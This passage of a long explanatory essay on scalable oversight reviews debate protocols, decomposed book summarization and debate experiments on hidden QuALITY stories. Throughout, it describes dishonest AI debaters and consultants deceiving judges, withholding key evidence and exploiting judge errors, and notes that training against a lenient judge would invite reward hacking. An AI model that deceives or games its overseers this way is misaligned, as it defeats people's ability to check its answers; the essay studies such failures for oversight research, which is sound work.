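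The theorem has other limitations. The computation that Bob may need grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims this factor is already about a billion, so Alice can use only a few per round. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. A version of the theorem from July 2026 corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

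If an honest argument is unstable, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure because Bob can still beat false arguments of the same kind. But Barnes and Christiano's problem was how to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and both lose under this protocol.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for every individual question. After Alice splits a claim, Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random using a fixed formula. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a claim when in truth most do not. She must have misrepresented at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If Alice says 50 of the 99 support it, a single misrepresented paper could change the result,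 and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses for relying on such a narrow margin.

With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer. About 3,000 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it with 95% probability. Checking every endpoint of the argument, with each claim split into 99 subclaims, would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

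Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for one judgement at a time. If checking a step takes human judgement, the bound for the computation of 2²⁰ steps is on the order of 2²⁰ judgements, because each stretch is correct only if both of its halves are (so ρ = 2) and there are 20 levels. The bound counts checks by Bob as well as by the judge, so Bob can still save the judge's time by predicting what a person would say about each step, if Bob can make a million such predictions.

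Robust arguments may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful, and they study checks on a single AI instead. If a conclusion stays the same whenever at most a small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it are wrong, the number of spot checks in one of their protocols is proportional to 1/ε. They consider this robustness a natural condition, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depended on every answer would not mean much. Researchers could often meet the condition by rephrasing questions or asking several people. If a conclusion does depend on every answer, somebody has to check them all.

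It is still unknown whether enough real questions have robust arguments. A medical claim supported by many independent trials probably has one, but a mathematical proof usually isn't robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof-checking language, and leave less exact subclaims to debate.

### Steps that a person cannot check

Premise 2 is more plausible for formal reasoning than for most other kinds. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see whether the conclusion follows from the premises, just as anyone can see that if all glorks are blue and this is a glork, then this is blue. Irving and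 colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this example and wondered whether a debater could sneak in a statement that only looks logical.

They are more doubtful about arguments that depend on informal concepts. People routinely reason with ideas they cannot turn into mechanical rules. An argument may also rely on a method the judge has no reason to trust. For example, a judge who had never encountered probabilistic reasoning would first have to be convinced that it was sound.

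Barnes and Christiano found a similar difficulty with human experts. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their concepts let them reason in far fewer steps, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument from simpler principles. An argument written for the layperson would then have a different structure from the expert's own reasoning, and the expert might be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. A failure of premise 1 or 2 can therefore cause premise 3 to fail too.

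People also make mistakes on steps they understand. A person who is right about 99% of steps has a 37% chance of checking 100 steps without an error. Debate leaves the judge only one step to check, but the debaters choose which one. In the halving protocol Bob chooses, so a dishonest Bob can win if even one of the million steps is a true step that he knows the judge would wrongly reject. At an error rate of 1%, there could be about 10,000 steps that the judge would wrongly reject. The judge's accuracy on typical steps is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy in a debate. Asking several judges helps only if they do not all make the same mistakes.

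Most of the theory does not address human error in checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does, by modeling a human who carries out the check and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly, and anyone applying them has to supply both rates for their own case.

### The four-colour proof and the chess engine

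The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so believing it meant relying on a kind of experiment. He compared this to a story about Martian mathematicians who accept certain results because a genius called Simon vouches for them.

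The proof presents an effort gap. Every case comes down to elementary questions about colouring a small map, and someone who doubts a case could work through it by hand with enough patience. Debate works well for the proof if Bob can rerun the program and name a case that fails. Random checks would work badly, because a single bad case would ruin the proof and a random pick would find it less than once in a thousand attempts. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant check a formal version of the whole proof, which left people far less to take on trust.

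A chess engine's move is harder to classify. Suppose an engine recommends a quiet pawn move and rates the resulting position as slightly better for White. The judge knows every rule of chess and can confirm that the move is legal. But the rating comes from searching many positions and scoring them with a network trained on a vast number of others, so the judge has no list of reasons to check. Accepting the rating is closer to taking Simon's word for it.

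In principle, the move still presents an effort gap. Chess is finite, so a person with unlimited time could follow every line of play to its end and learn whether the move wins, draws or loses. No practical amount of time would be nearly enough, and the engine cannot do it either.

Debate offers a shortcut, which Irving and colleagues describe using the game of Go. One copy of the program plays the recommended move, another copy looks for the best reply, and they continue until the game is over. A novice who could not have judged the first move can see who won. The result is evidence about the move but not proof, because both copies may misjudge a position in the same way. The judge also does not learn why the move was good, but if the judge only has to be right, watching enough games may be enough to reach the required accuracy.

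This works because a chess game soon reaches a position that anyone can score. Many expert judgements have no such endpoint. The nearest equivalent for a plan to release a powerful AI system would be to carry out the plan and see what happened, but the purpose of oversight is to judge the plan before it is carried out.

### What the reduction needs

A competence gap reduces to an effort gap, and help can close it, if the following conditions hold for the judgement in question:

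- The correct answer has an argument whose steps people can check, or a way of playing the matter out to a result that they can recognise.
- The AI arguing for the correct answer can find this argument and defend any part of it. An argument that exists only in principle is no help.
- People are right about the steps that a dishonest debater would choose to show them, and not only about typical steps.
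- When the answer is wrong, either the opposing AI can locate a flaw, or the argument must contain so many flaws that random checks will find one.

More capable AI will not necessarily make these conditions easier to meet. A stronger model may be better at finding flaws and explaining its conclusions in simple steps, but it may also reach more of its conclusions through concepts that cannot be explained briefly in terms a person can check.

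Most questions about a short story meet the conditions easily. The evidence is usually a passage or two, which a debater with the text can find and a judge can read. Success on such questions is therefore a weak test of premises 1 and 2, the premises that would turn a competence gap into an effort gap.

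## Book summarization as a test of limited reading time

Summarising a novel tests decomposition harder than answering a question about a short story does, because a good summary draws on the whole book. It is also a clear case of an effort gap. Someone who has read the book can usually tell a good summary from a bad one, but Wu and colleagues found that their labellers (the people they paid to write and judge summaries) took more than 12 hours on average to read one book. That was too long to spend on each of the tens of thousands of judgements used to train their model. OpenAI described the project in 2021 as the first large-scale experiment on scaling alignment techniques. Its summaries are poor by current standards, but the way people judged them still shows the benefits and drawbacks of decomposition.

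### From a passage to a book

The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, and 2,048 of them make roughly 1,500 words.) The training books averaged more than 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues therefore built each summary in stages:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible.
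2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees summaries of the passages just before, so that it knows roughly where the story has got to.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result. A typical book has about 20 summaries at this level.
4. The model summarises those summaries, up to eight at a time, and so on until one summary of at most 384 tokens covers the whole book.

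Labellers trained the model by writing summaries and by comparing the model's attempts. At the bottom level, a labeller spent about two and a half minutes reading a passage, then compared three summaries in pairs, taking about a minute and a half per pair. A good summary had to be accurate and coherent, and cover the important points without unimportant detail. At higher levels, labellers also looked for summaries that conveyed larger themes rather than listing events. Their comparisons trained a reward model, which then trained the summariser.

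Labellers compared each summary only with the text that the model had just summarised. Above the bottom level, that text was itself a set of summaries, usually written by the model. This limited what each person could verify:

| Labeller's task | Text to judge against | Could verify | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a passage | The passage, with summaries of what came before | Whether the summary fits the passage | Whether later events change what the passage means |
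| Summary of 10 to 13 summaries | Those summaries | Whether it keeps their main points | Whether they are true, or left out something important |
| Summary of the whole book | The last few summaries | Whether it reads well and covers them | Anything in the book itself |

A labeller at the top could therefore approve a false summary without making any mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original where something looked wrong. They chose the simpler rule partly because the model could not take in enough text at once and partly because the alternative would have been harder for labellers. The tree still makes errors easier to trace, since someone who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary can follow it down, level by level, to the passage it came from.

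### Forty books read in full

To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues closed the effort gap by paying labellers to read whole books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. Most were considerably worse. The two readers had both read the whole book, yet they disagreed just over 20% of the time about which of two model summaries was better, so there was no exact reference answer for scoring a judge who had not read it.

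Reading a book and writing a summary took more than 13 hours, while a single task in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes. This is the basis for the estimate that collecting data without decomposition would take over 50 times as long per data point. The labelling time that produced about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the saving would be smaller if each reader judged many summaries of the same book.

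The experiment measured how good the model became, which is only indirect evidence of how well the labellers judged summaries. A more direct test would have shown the same pairs of book summaries to people who had read the book and to people who had read only the lower-level summaries, then counted how often both groups chose the same summary. Without that comparison, it is unclear how closely the judgement of a labeller who spent 15 minutes matched that of a reader who spent 12 hours.

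### How errors compound

Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree, which is a strong hint that the labellers missed something. Summaries that looked acceptable against their immediate input combined into a worse summary of the book. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors from every level ending up in the final text.

The labellers complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed one's actions to another. In its summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, the narrator's brother dies of a heroin overdose twice, once as Buzz and once as Nana. A labeller who had only the lower summaries would have had little reason to suspect that Buzz and Nana were the same person.

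*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on solving problems by splitting them up, gives a formula for the strictest case, in which one wrong part spoils the whole. If each task splits into b parts, the chance r(d) that a tree with d levels of splitting comes out right is

r(d) = ρ × r(d − 1)ᵇ

where ρ is the chance of combining the parts correctly. If the model summarises each passage correctly 99% of the time and never makes a mistake in combining them, all 200 passages will be right only 13% of the time. Book summaries are more forgiving than this, because most details of a passage never reach the top. But a mistake about who died, or who married whom, is likely to get there.

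The remedy in *Odds Law* is to check every part. A tree of about 224 summaries has a 95% chance of being free of errors if the error rate for each summary is about 1 in 4,500. Repeated checks can achieve this rate without much extra work, provided that each check passes right answers more often than wrong ones. The checks in the book experiment met this condition only for new mistakes, because comparing a chapter summary with the passage summaries below it cannot reveal an error that the passage summaries already contain.

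Errors can also compound without decomposition. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that one mistake can spoil a single long chain of reasoning. Splitting the work offers some protection, because the model discards its working on each subtask and passes on only the result.

Training on the whole tree did not help. Models trained only on the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the first summary that combined them, did about as well on full books as models trained at every level. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to work from were less coherent. Poor summaries low in the tree therefore mislead the model and also make the human feedback at higher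 levels less reliable.

### Themes that no single passage contains

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A labeller who had read no further could reasonably have accepted this. The error is easy to fix because anyone who reads the surrounding pages will see it.

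Wu and colleagues also describe a failure that is harder to fix. Suppose resentment builds up between two characters through dozens of small details, such as a curt reply or an unanswered letter. Each detail is too minor to belong in a summary of its chapter. The labelling instructions penalised summaries for including small details, so a labeller is right to prefer the version without the curt reply. The labeller at the next level therefore sees no trace of the resentment, and the final summary omits one of the book's main themes even though every labeller judged correctly.

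Decomposition has replaced an effort gap with an information gap, so giving these labellers more time would not help. Someone could study a 600-token passage for a week without learning that the curt reply was the first of thirty. The accuracy curve a(t) levels off too low, and it would rise only if the labeller saw the rest of the book.

Many readers who read the whole book would notice many such themes, so in those cases the original problem was still a shortage of time. But the method was supposed to make reading the whole book unnecessary, and people can catch this kind of error only by reading all or nearly all of it. The first premise of the argument for reducing competence gaps to effort gaps is that a hard judgement can be split into short, simple steps. That premise fails here for this way of splitting the task, even though ordinary readers make the judgement without special training.

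Later work suggests that readers often know whether a claim about a book is true without being able to point to the evidence. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked people who had already read a novel to check claims about it and quote supporting passages. One annotator could tell immediately whether the book dealt with the scars of colonialism but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another said that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book."

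Some of the difficulty also comes from a lack of skill. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gave models the full text of a novel and a piece of literary criticism with one quotation removed, and asked them to supply the missing quotation. The models had all the material but still struggled with subtle literary cues. A human judge who reads the whole book but misses its irony also has a competence gap.

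A better way of splitting the task could recover some of what is lost. Wu and colleagues gave the model a question about the book at every level of the tree, so that it could look for relevant details as it summarised. In a sample of 100 questions, the final text contained a correct answer to 29, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Many of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied, so neither number could have come close to 100. The same approach might work for the resentment, but someone would first have to suspect it in order to ask of each passage whether the two characters were on good terms.

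### Christiano's defence of the experiment

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, has defended the experiment by arguing that the amount of human data it needs does not grow with the length of the book, or grows at most logarithmically. If each summary combines ten others, a book ten times as long adds only one level to the tree of summaries. An evaluation method for superhuman systems needs this property because people will have to keep using it for tasks where producing or judging even one complete example is impractical.

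The results support this part of the defence. In the early phases, labellers worked on opening passages that made up about 6% of a typical book, and the resulting model handled the remaining 94% about as well as one trained on passages from throughout the book. Both models' summaries were modest in quality, so the results show that the feedback transferred to later pages and higher levels, but not that the feedback was good enough.

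Christiano accepted that the method would produce worse summaries than training a model directly on whole books. Good summaries would eventually require more flexible decomposition. For example, if an unfamiliar character appeared in the second chapter, the model should be able to ask a copy of itself that had read the first chapter who the character was. In retrospect, he thought the team should probably have started with something like this. Without it, people overseeing tasks too large to inspect would have to rely on measures of the end result, such as whether a plan earned a high reward once carried out.

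Christiano's larger concession was that it is hard to practise overseeing superhuman systems while the available systems are worse than people at most things. GPT-3 could see only a few pages at a time, and any labeller could have understood the book better by spending a weekend reading it. Christiano would have preferred to do oversight research with the longest texts a model could handle, but the texts GPT-3 could handle were too short to make decomposition interesting.

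### Checking summaries when models can read the whole book

That limitation has largely gone. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 accept about a million tokens, enough for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words. Researchers still merge summaries of chunks when a book is too long for the model they are using, as *BookAsSumQA* (2025) does, but now they could often use a model with a longer context if their budget allowed.

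Language models do not always summarize a book better when they have its full text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had two models summarize 25 classics, both from the full text and from memory. The full-text summaries usually won, but for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others, the summaries from memory often scored higher. The same two models judged which summary in each pair was more complete without seeing the book, so an invented episode could have counted in a summary's favour. People examined only some of the summaries, for four books, and generally agreed with the models.

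Checking summaries is still slow for people. Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels for pleasure, so that no one had to read a book for the study. Checking five model-written summaries of a book still took about 11 hours, or more than five minutes for each of the roughly 120 claims per book. The whole project cost $5,200. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), people checked summaries sentence by sentence, and locating the relevant evidence took the most time.

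Judging a summary as a whole is quicker but less dependable. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but people seem to have accepted many summaries in which most sentences were right. In the four collections, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had approved contained a sentence that all five of the study's model judges rejected. When an annotator reviewed a sample of those sentences, between 50% and 89% were real errors. The summaries were short, averaging two to eight sentences, and the samples were small. Still, people who judge a summary as a whole overlook false parts, which is the reverse of the lost theme, and since judging only the parts can miss an error in the whole, an overseer would need to check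 both.

Models read quickly enough to check a summary against the entire book, and several studies have tested how well they do it. In 2024, Kim and colleagues got their best automatic results from Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in view. It scored 58 out of 100 on false claims by a measure called F1, which falls if the checker misses errors or raises false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39 with the entire book but only 26 with just the quotations that human annotators had chosen as evidence, which left out context that the model needed.

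Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) also found, in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, that models did much better when a single sentence settled a claim than when they had to reason about the whole novel. One example from their benchmark, NoCha, concerns a "reagents key" in a fantasy novel. One claim says that a character works out which portal the key opens, and the other says that she cannot. The second is true, because the object turns out to be a cure for poisoning, not a key. A checker who relied on the passage where the object first appears would be misled in the same way as the reader of the marriage proposal. Models often gave inaccurate explanations for claims they had labelled correctly, so a person who relied on the explanation to supervise the model could be misled even when the label was right.

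More recent models do better. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound summaries from faulty ones for novel extracts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its main score averages the share of sound summaries that a model accepts and the share of faulty ones that it catches, so guessing gives 50%. At the longest length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83%, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%, each with a margin of error of eight or nine points. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Two people who reviewed some of the summaries reached an agreement score of 0.902, but their task was easier because they saw a sound summary and a faulty one side by side.

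Length alone no longer explains the errors. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) reports that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of a novel's plot, setting and elapsed time beyond 64,000 tokens. In *LongNovel*, though, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no worse at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000. Some of the mistakes models still make in *LongNovel* resemble the lost theme of 2021, since the models fail to connect a series of specific actions with a correct general description.

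*LongNovel* also tested decomposition directly, by matching short pieces of a summary with the most relevant parts of the novel and rejecting the summary if any piece failed. At 100,000 tokens, this lowered the score of an older model, DeepSeek-V3, from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.2 went from 74% to 75%. The paper's explanation is that more pieces mean more decisions, and a checker that often makes mistakes will get at least one wrong. Decomposition is therefore least useful for the weak judges who most need help, unless the steps become easy enough that these judges get almost all of them right.

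*LLM-ReSum* (2026) suggests that models are worse at judging omissions than false statements. On reports averaging 27,000 words, model ratings of how well a summary covered its source had almost no correlation with people's ratings, or a negative one. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) found that when models assessed a whole book in one pass, their criticisms were often too generic to fit the particular story. Working through the book in sections gave them access to all the details, while working from a summary took less computation.

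If developers use a model's verdicts as a training signal, the direction of its errors also matters. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a model judge with two people who checked the same facts in summaries of meetings. On facts where the two people agreed with each other but not with the model, the model was too lenient 87% to 94% of the time. Meetings are much shorter than novels, so the rate may differ for books. But training a summariser against a judge this lenient would invite reward hacking.

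## Debates about a passage the judge cannot read

Labellers who judged whole-book summaries could not see the book because the method was meant to save them from reading it. In the best-known debate experiments, researchers deliberately withhold the text from the judge. Two debaters read a short story, and a judge who has not read it decides which of them is right about it, using only their arguments and a few short quotations. The judge's ignorance of the story represents a layperson's ignorance of a subject.

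### How the debates work

The questions come from QuALITY, and each debate uses two of the four possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. In an example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), passengers are trapped on an alien ship, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

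A debater defending the wrong answer can quote a line in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argue that only bounty hunters would care. The honest debater can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who cannot read the story cannot check this directly, but can wait to see whether the other debater quotes a line that mentions them. If no such line appears, the judge has some evidence that the honest debater is right about the story.

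This kind of debate works only if the quotations are real. Software compares each one with the story and marks those that match. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

Fiction works well for these debates because a judge is unlikely to know the answer already. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's initial estimate was within five percentage points of 50%.

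### Two experiments that found no benefit

In the first debate experiments on QuALITY, judges could read the passage, but only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave online workers 90 seconds with it. The workers saw either the passage alone, the passage with snippets that hired writers had picked out as evidence, or the passage with both the snippets and an argument for each answer. They were most accurate with the passage and snippets, and adding the arguments did not help.

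Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. In their second experiment, they added a round of counter-arguments, chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time, and judges who saw none were right 74.8% of the time. When the pay scheme gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

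Both experiments tested an effort gap, since the judges could read any part of the story but had no time to read it all.

### Debates between students

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Judges competed for the best average score, which they earned by the formula

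score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives up at once and says 50% scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and ends at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge could reach only about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or contained mistakes. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The quotations in a typical debate revealed only about 3.5% of the story, so judges were not reading most of it through quotations.

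The consultancies show why a judge needs the second debater. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant withheld a crucial piece of evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

The result was different when GPT-4 argued in place of the students. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the students did, and often repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who reached the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. This makes it a weak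 test of debate, because a judge hardly needs an opposing debater to expose a consultant that deceives so badly.

The evidence from the human debates is fairly thin. There were only about 150 debates and 96 consultancies. The researchers began the consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. After they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049. The judges' scores are also less impressive than their accuracy. They averaged −0.89 in human debates, only slightly better than the score for giving up at once, and −1.24 in human consultancies, which is worse than giving up. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, and judges who were at least 95% sure of their verdict in a debate were right only 88% of the time.

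### Debates between models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with stronger AI debaters and far more data. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo. Each debate lasted three rounds, and every transcript had the same word limit so that debate could not win by giving the judge more to read. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo and 21 people judged the debates without seeing the story.

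| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | at least 89% (other readers) |

For the model judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, while consultancy closed about 13%. The human figure is harder to calculate because the 89% score comes from QuALITY's original readers on a wider set of questions, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all those readers had answered correctly. If a careful reader would score 100% on those questions, debate closed 70% of the human judges' gap.

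Human judges could also tell which of their verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the team had made models debate well enough for results to start appearing.

Khan and colleagues then asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They made a debater more persuasive as follows:

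1. The debater writes up to 16 versions of its next argument.
2. Another model, which cannot see the story, estimates how likely each version is to win over the judge.
3. The debater uses the version with the best chance.

This procedure does not depend on the correct answer. Even so, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker models. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is the result that matters most for oversight, because developers could train a model to win debates on questions whose answers nobody knows.

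Consultants showed the opposite trend. The more persuasive they were, the less accurate the judge became. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

Some of the decline may be due to a gullible judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters instead of picking among their arguments. Judges still became more accurate as debaters improved, though the gain was a modest 4% or so according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. But when debaters and consultants had only one turn, judges also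 became more accurate as consultants improved. The finding that better debaters help the judge has therefore been more consistent than the finding that better consultants make the judge less accurate.

The follow-up also separated the effect of training from the effect of the format. In its single-turn version, neither debater could reply to the other, so a debate looked exactly like two consultants making opposite cases. Before training, judges were equally accurate with debaters and consultants. Afterwards, they were more accurate with models trained to debate than with models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent seems to have taught the models to make arguments that helped the judge.

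### Quotations and arguments

Michael and colleagues offered three reasons for getting a better result than Parrish and colleagues. Their debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, and their judges could ask questions but could not look at the passage. Later results make the length and the questions less likely explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. The remaining explanation is access to the text, since a judge who can skim a story and search it for names has less need of a debater.

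Judges seem to have benefited mostly from the debaters' quotations. When Khan and colleagues varied what debaters could send, the model judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. Explanations in the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side. The people in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment also did best with snippets and no arguments. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 of the 16 human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

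*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which still uses hidden QuALITY stories, defends the design because it forces the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments. These results suggest the judge decides largely on the quality of the evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, draw a similar conclusion because debate helps less when the judge can see the passage. They suggest that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it check an answer.

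Finding evidence is still useful, and an opponent clearly makes it more reliable. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which was a factor in 67% of them. The debater often failed to use a line from the story that would have settled the matter. A more skilled debater would make this mistake less often. In the consultancies, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a dishonest consultant who withheld the key evidence, and a more skilled consultant would probably do this more often.

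### How the researchers chose the test

Khan and colleagues did not begin with hidden stories. An appendix to their paper describes earlier attempts in which the judge could see everything that the debaters saw:

- GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten collections, including MMLU. On nine of the ten, debate did worse than simply having the model answer the question.
- Claude 2, a weaker model, judged debates between copies of GPT-4. On tasks such as MMLU, it did no better than when it answered alone.
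- On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case for the right answer.

Dan Valentine, one of the paper's lead authors, said in an online discussion that the team spent only a few weeks on these attempts before moving to QuALITY, and that he doesn't consider the failures strong evidence against debate.

The appendix gives sensible reasons for the move. A judge who already knows most of the answers can ignore the debate, and then the experiment cannot show whether one way of running debates is better than another. Hiding the story forces the judge to use what the debaters provide. It also let the researchers use their best model as the judge, which mattered because weaker models were easily misled. Using a long story also made wrong answers easier to defend. On MMLU, models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded, but a long story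 usually contains a few lines that can make a wrong answer look right.

Each of these reasons also makes it easier for debate to succeed. On the earlier collections, a model answering alone was already right more than 70% of the time, so debate had a high score to beat. On QuALITY, the judge was guessing without the story, so almost any honest information would have helped. The rise from 48% to 76% is therefore weak evidence for debate. The comparison with consultancy is more informative, because the consultancy judge also lacked the story and received verified quotations.

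Both teams also selected questions that can be answered from the text. They kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and preferred those that hurried readers had got wrong. This is reasonable when an experiment needs reliable reference answers, but it excludes questions on which informed people disagree.

Much the same thing had happened at New York University, where two of the researchers behind the experiments with 90 seconds and five minutes of reading later worked with Michael on the version with no access at all. In both cases, researchers found no benefit from debate, changed the test so that the judge depended more on the debaters, and then found a benefit. Nobody concealed this, and refining a test until it can detect something is normal in a young field. The successes establish that debate helps on at least one kind of task, but estimating how often it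 would help on a task that nobody had picked for the purpose requires counting the failures too.

Valentine would become less optimistic about debate if GPT-5 debaters could not help a GPT-4 judge on questions where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, with no information hidden from the judge. The Google DeepMind paper reports that in one such comparison, with weaker models judging stronger ones, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge directly.

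### What a hidden story cannot stand in for

A judge who cannot read the story has a pure information gap. The model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 92.5% when given the full text, so it had the skills the questions required. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only "a limited notion of expertise gap", and Khan and colleagues list the same limitation.

Anyone who reads English can understand a quotation about the alien ship's worry about its masters. But suppose the hidden text is an algebra textbook, and the debaters disagree about whether a certain finite group is "solvable". One quotes a line stating that every finite group of odd order is solvable. The other quotes a line stating that no group with a non-abelian simple subgroup is solvable. The software confirms that both lines are in the book, and both are true. Only one can apply to this group,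 and a judge who has never studied algebra can't tell which. The debaters could explain the terms, but then the judge would be relying on their explanations, which were the part of the debate that helped least in the experiments with stories.

Michael and colleagues raise the harder case of a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds wrong, which comes from thousands of examples and which no short extract would justify. Although 3.5% of a story was enough to settle most disputes, that result depends on the stories and the questions, and it may not hold for other kinds of knowledge. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, Samuel Bowman said the field would need a harder benchmark than QuALITY and proposed GPQA.

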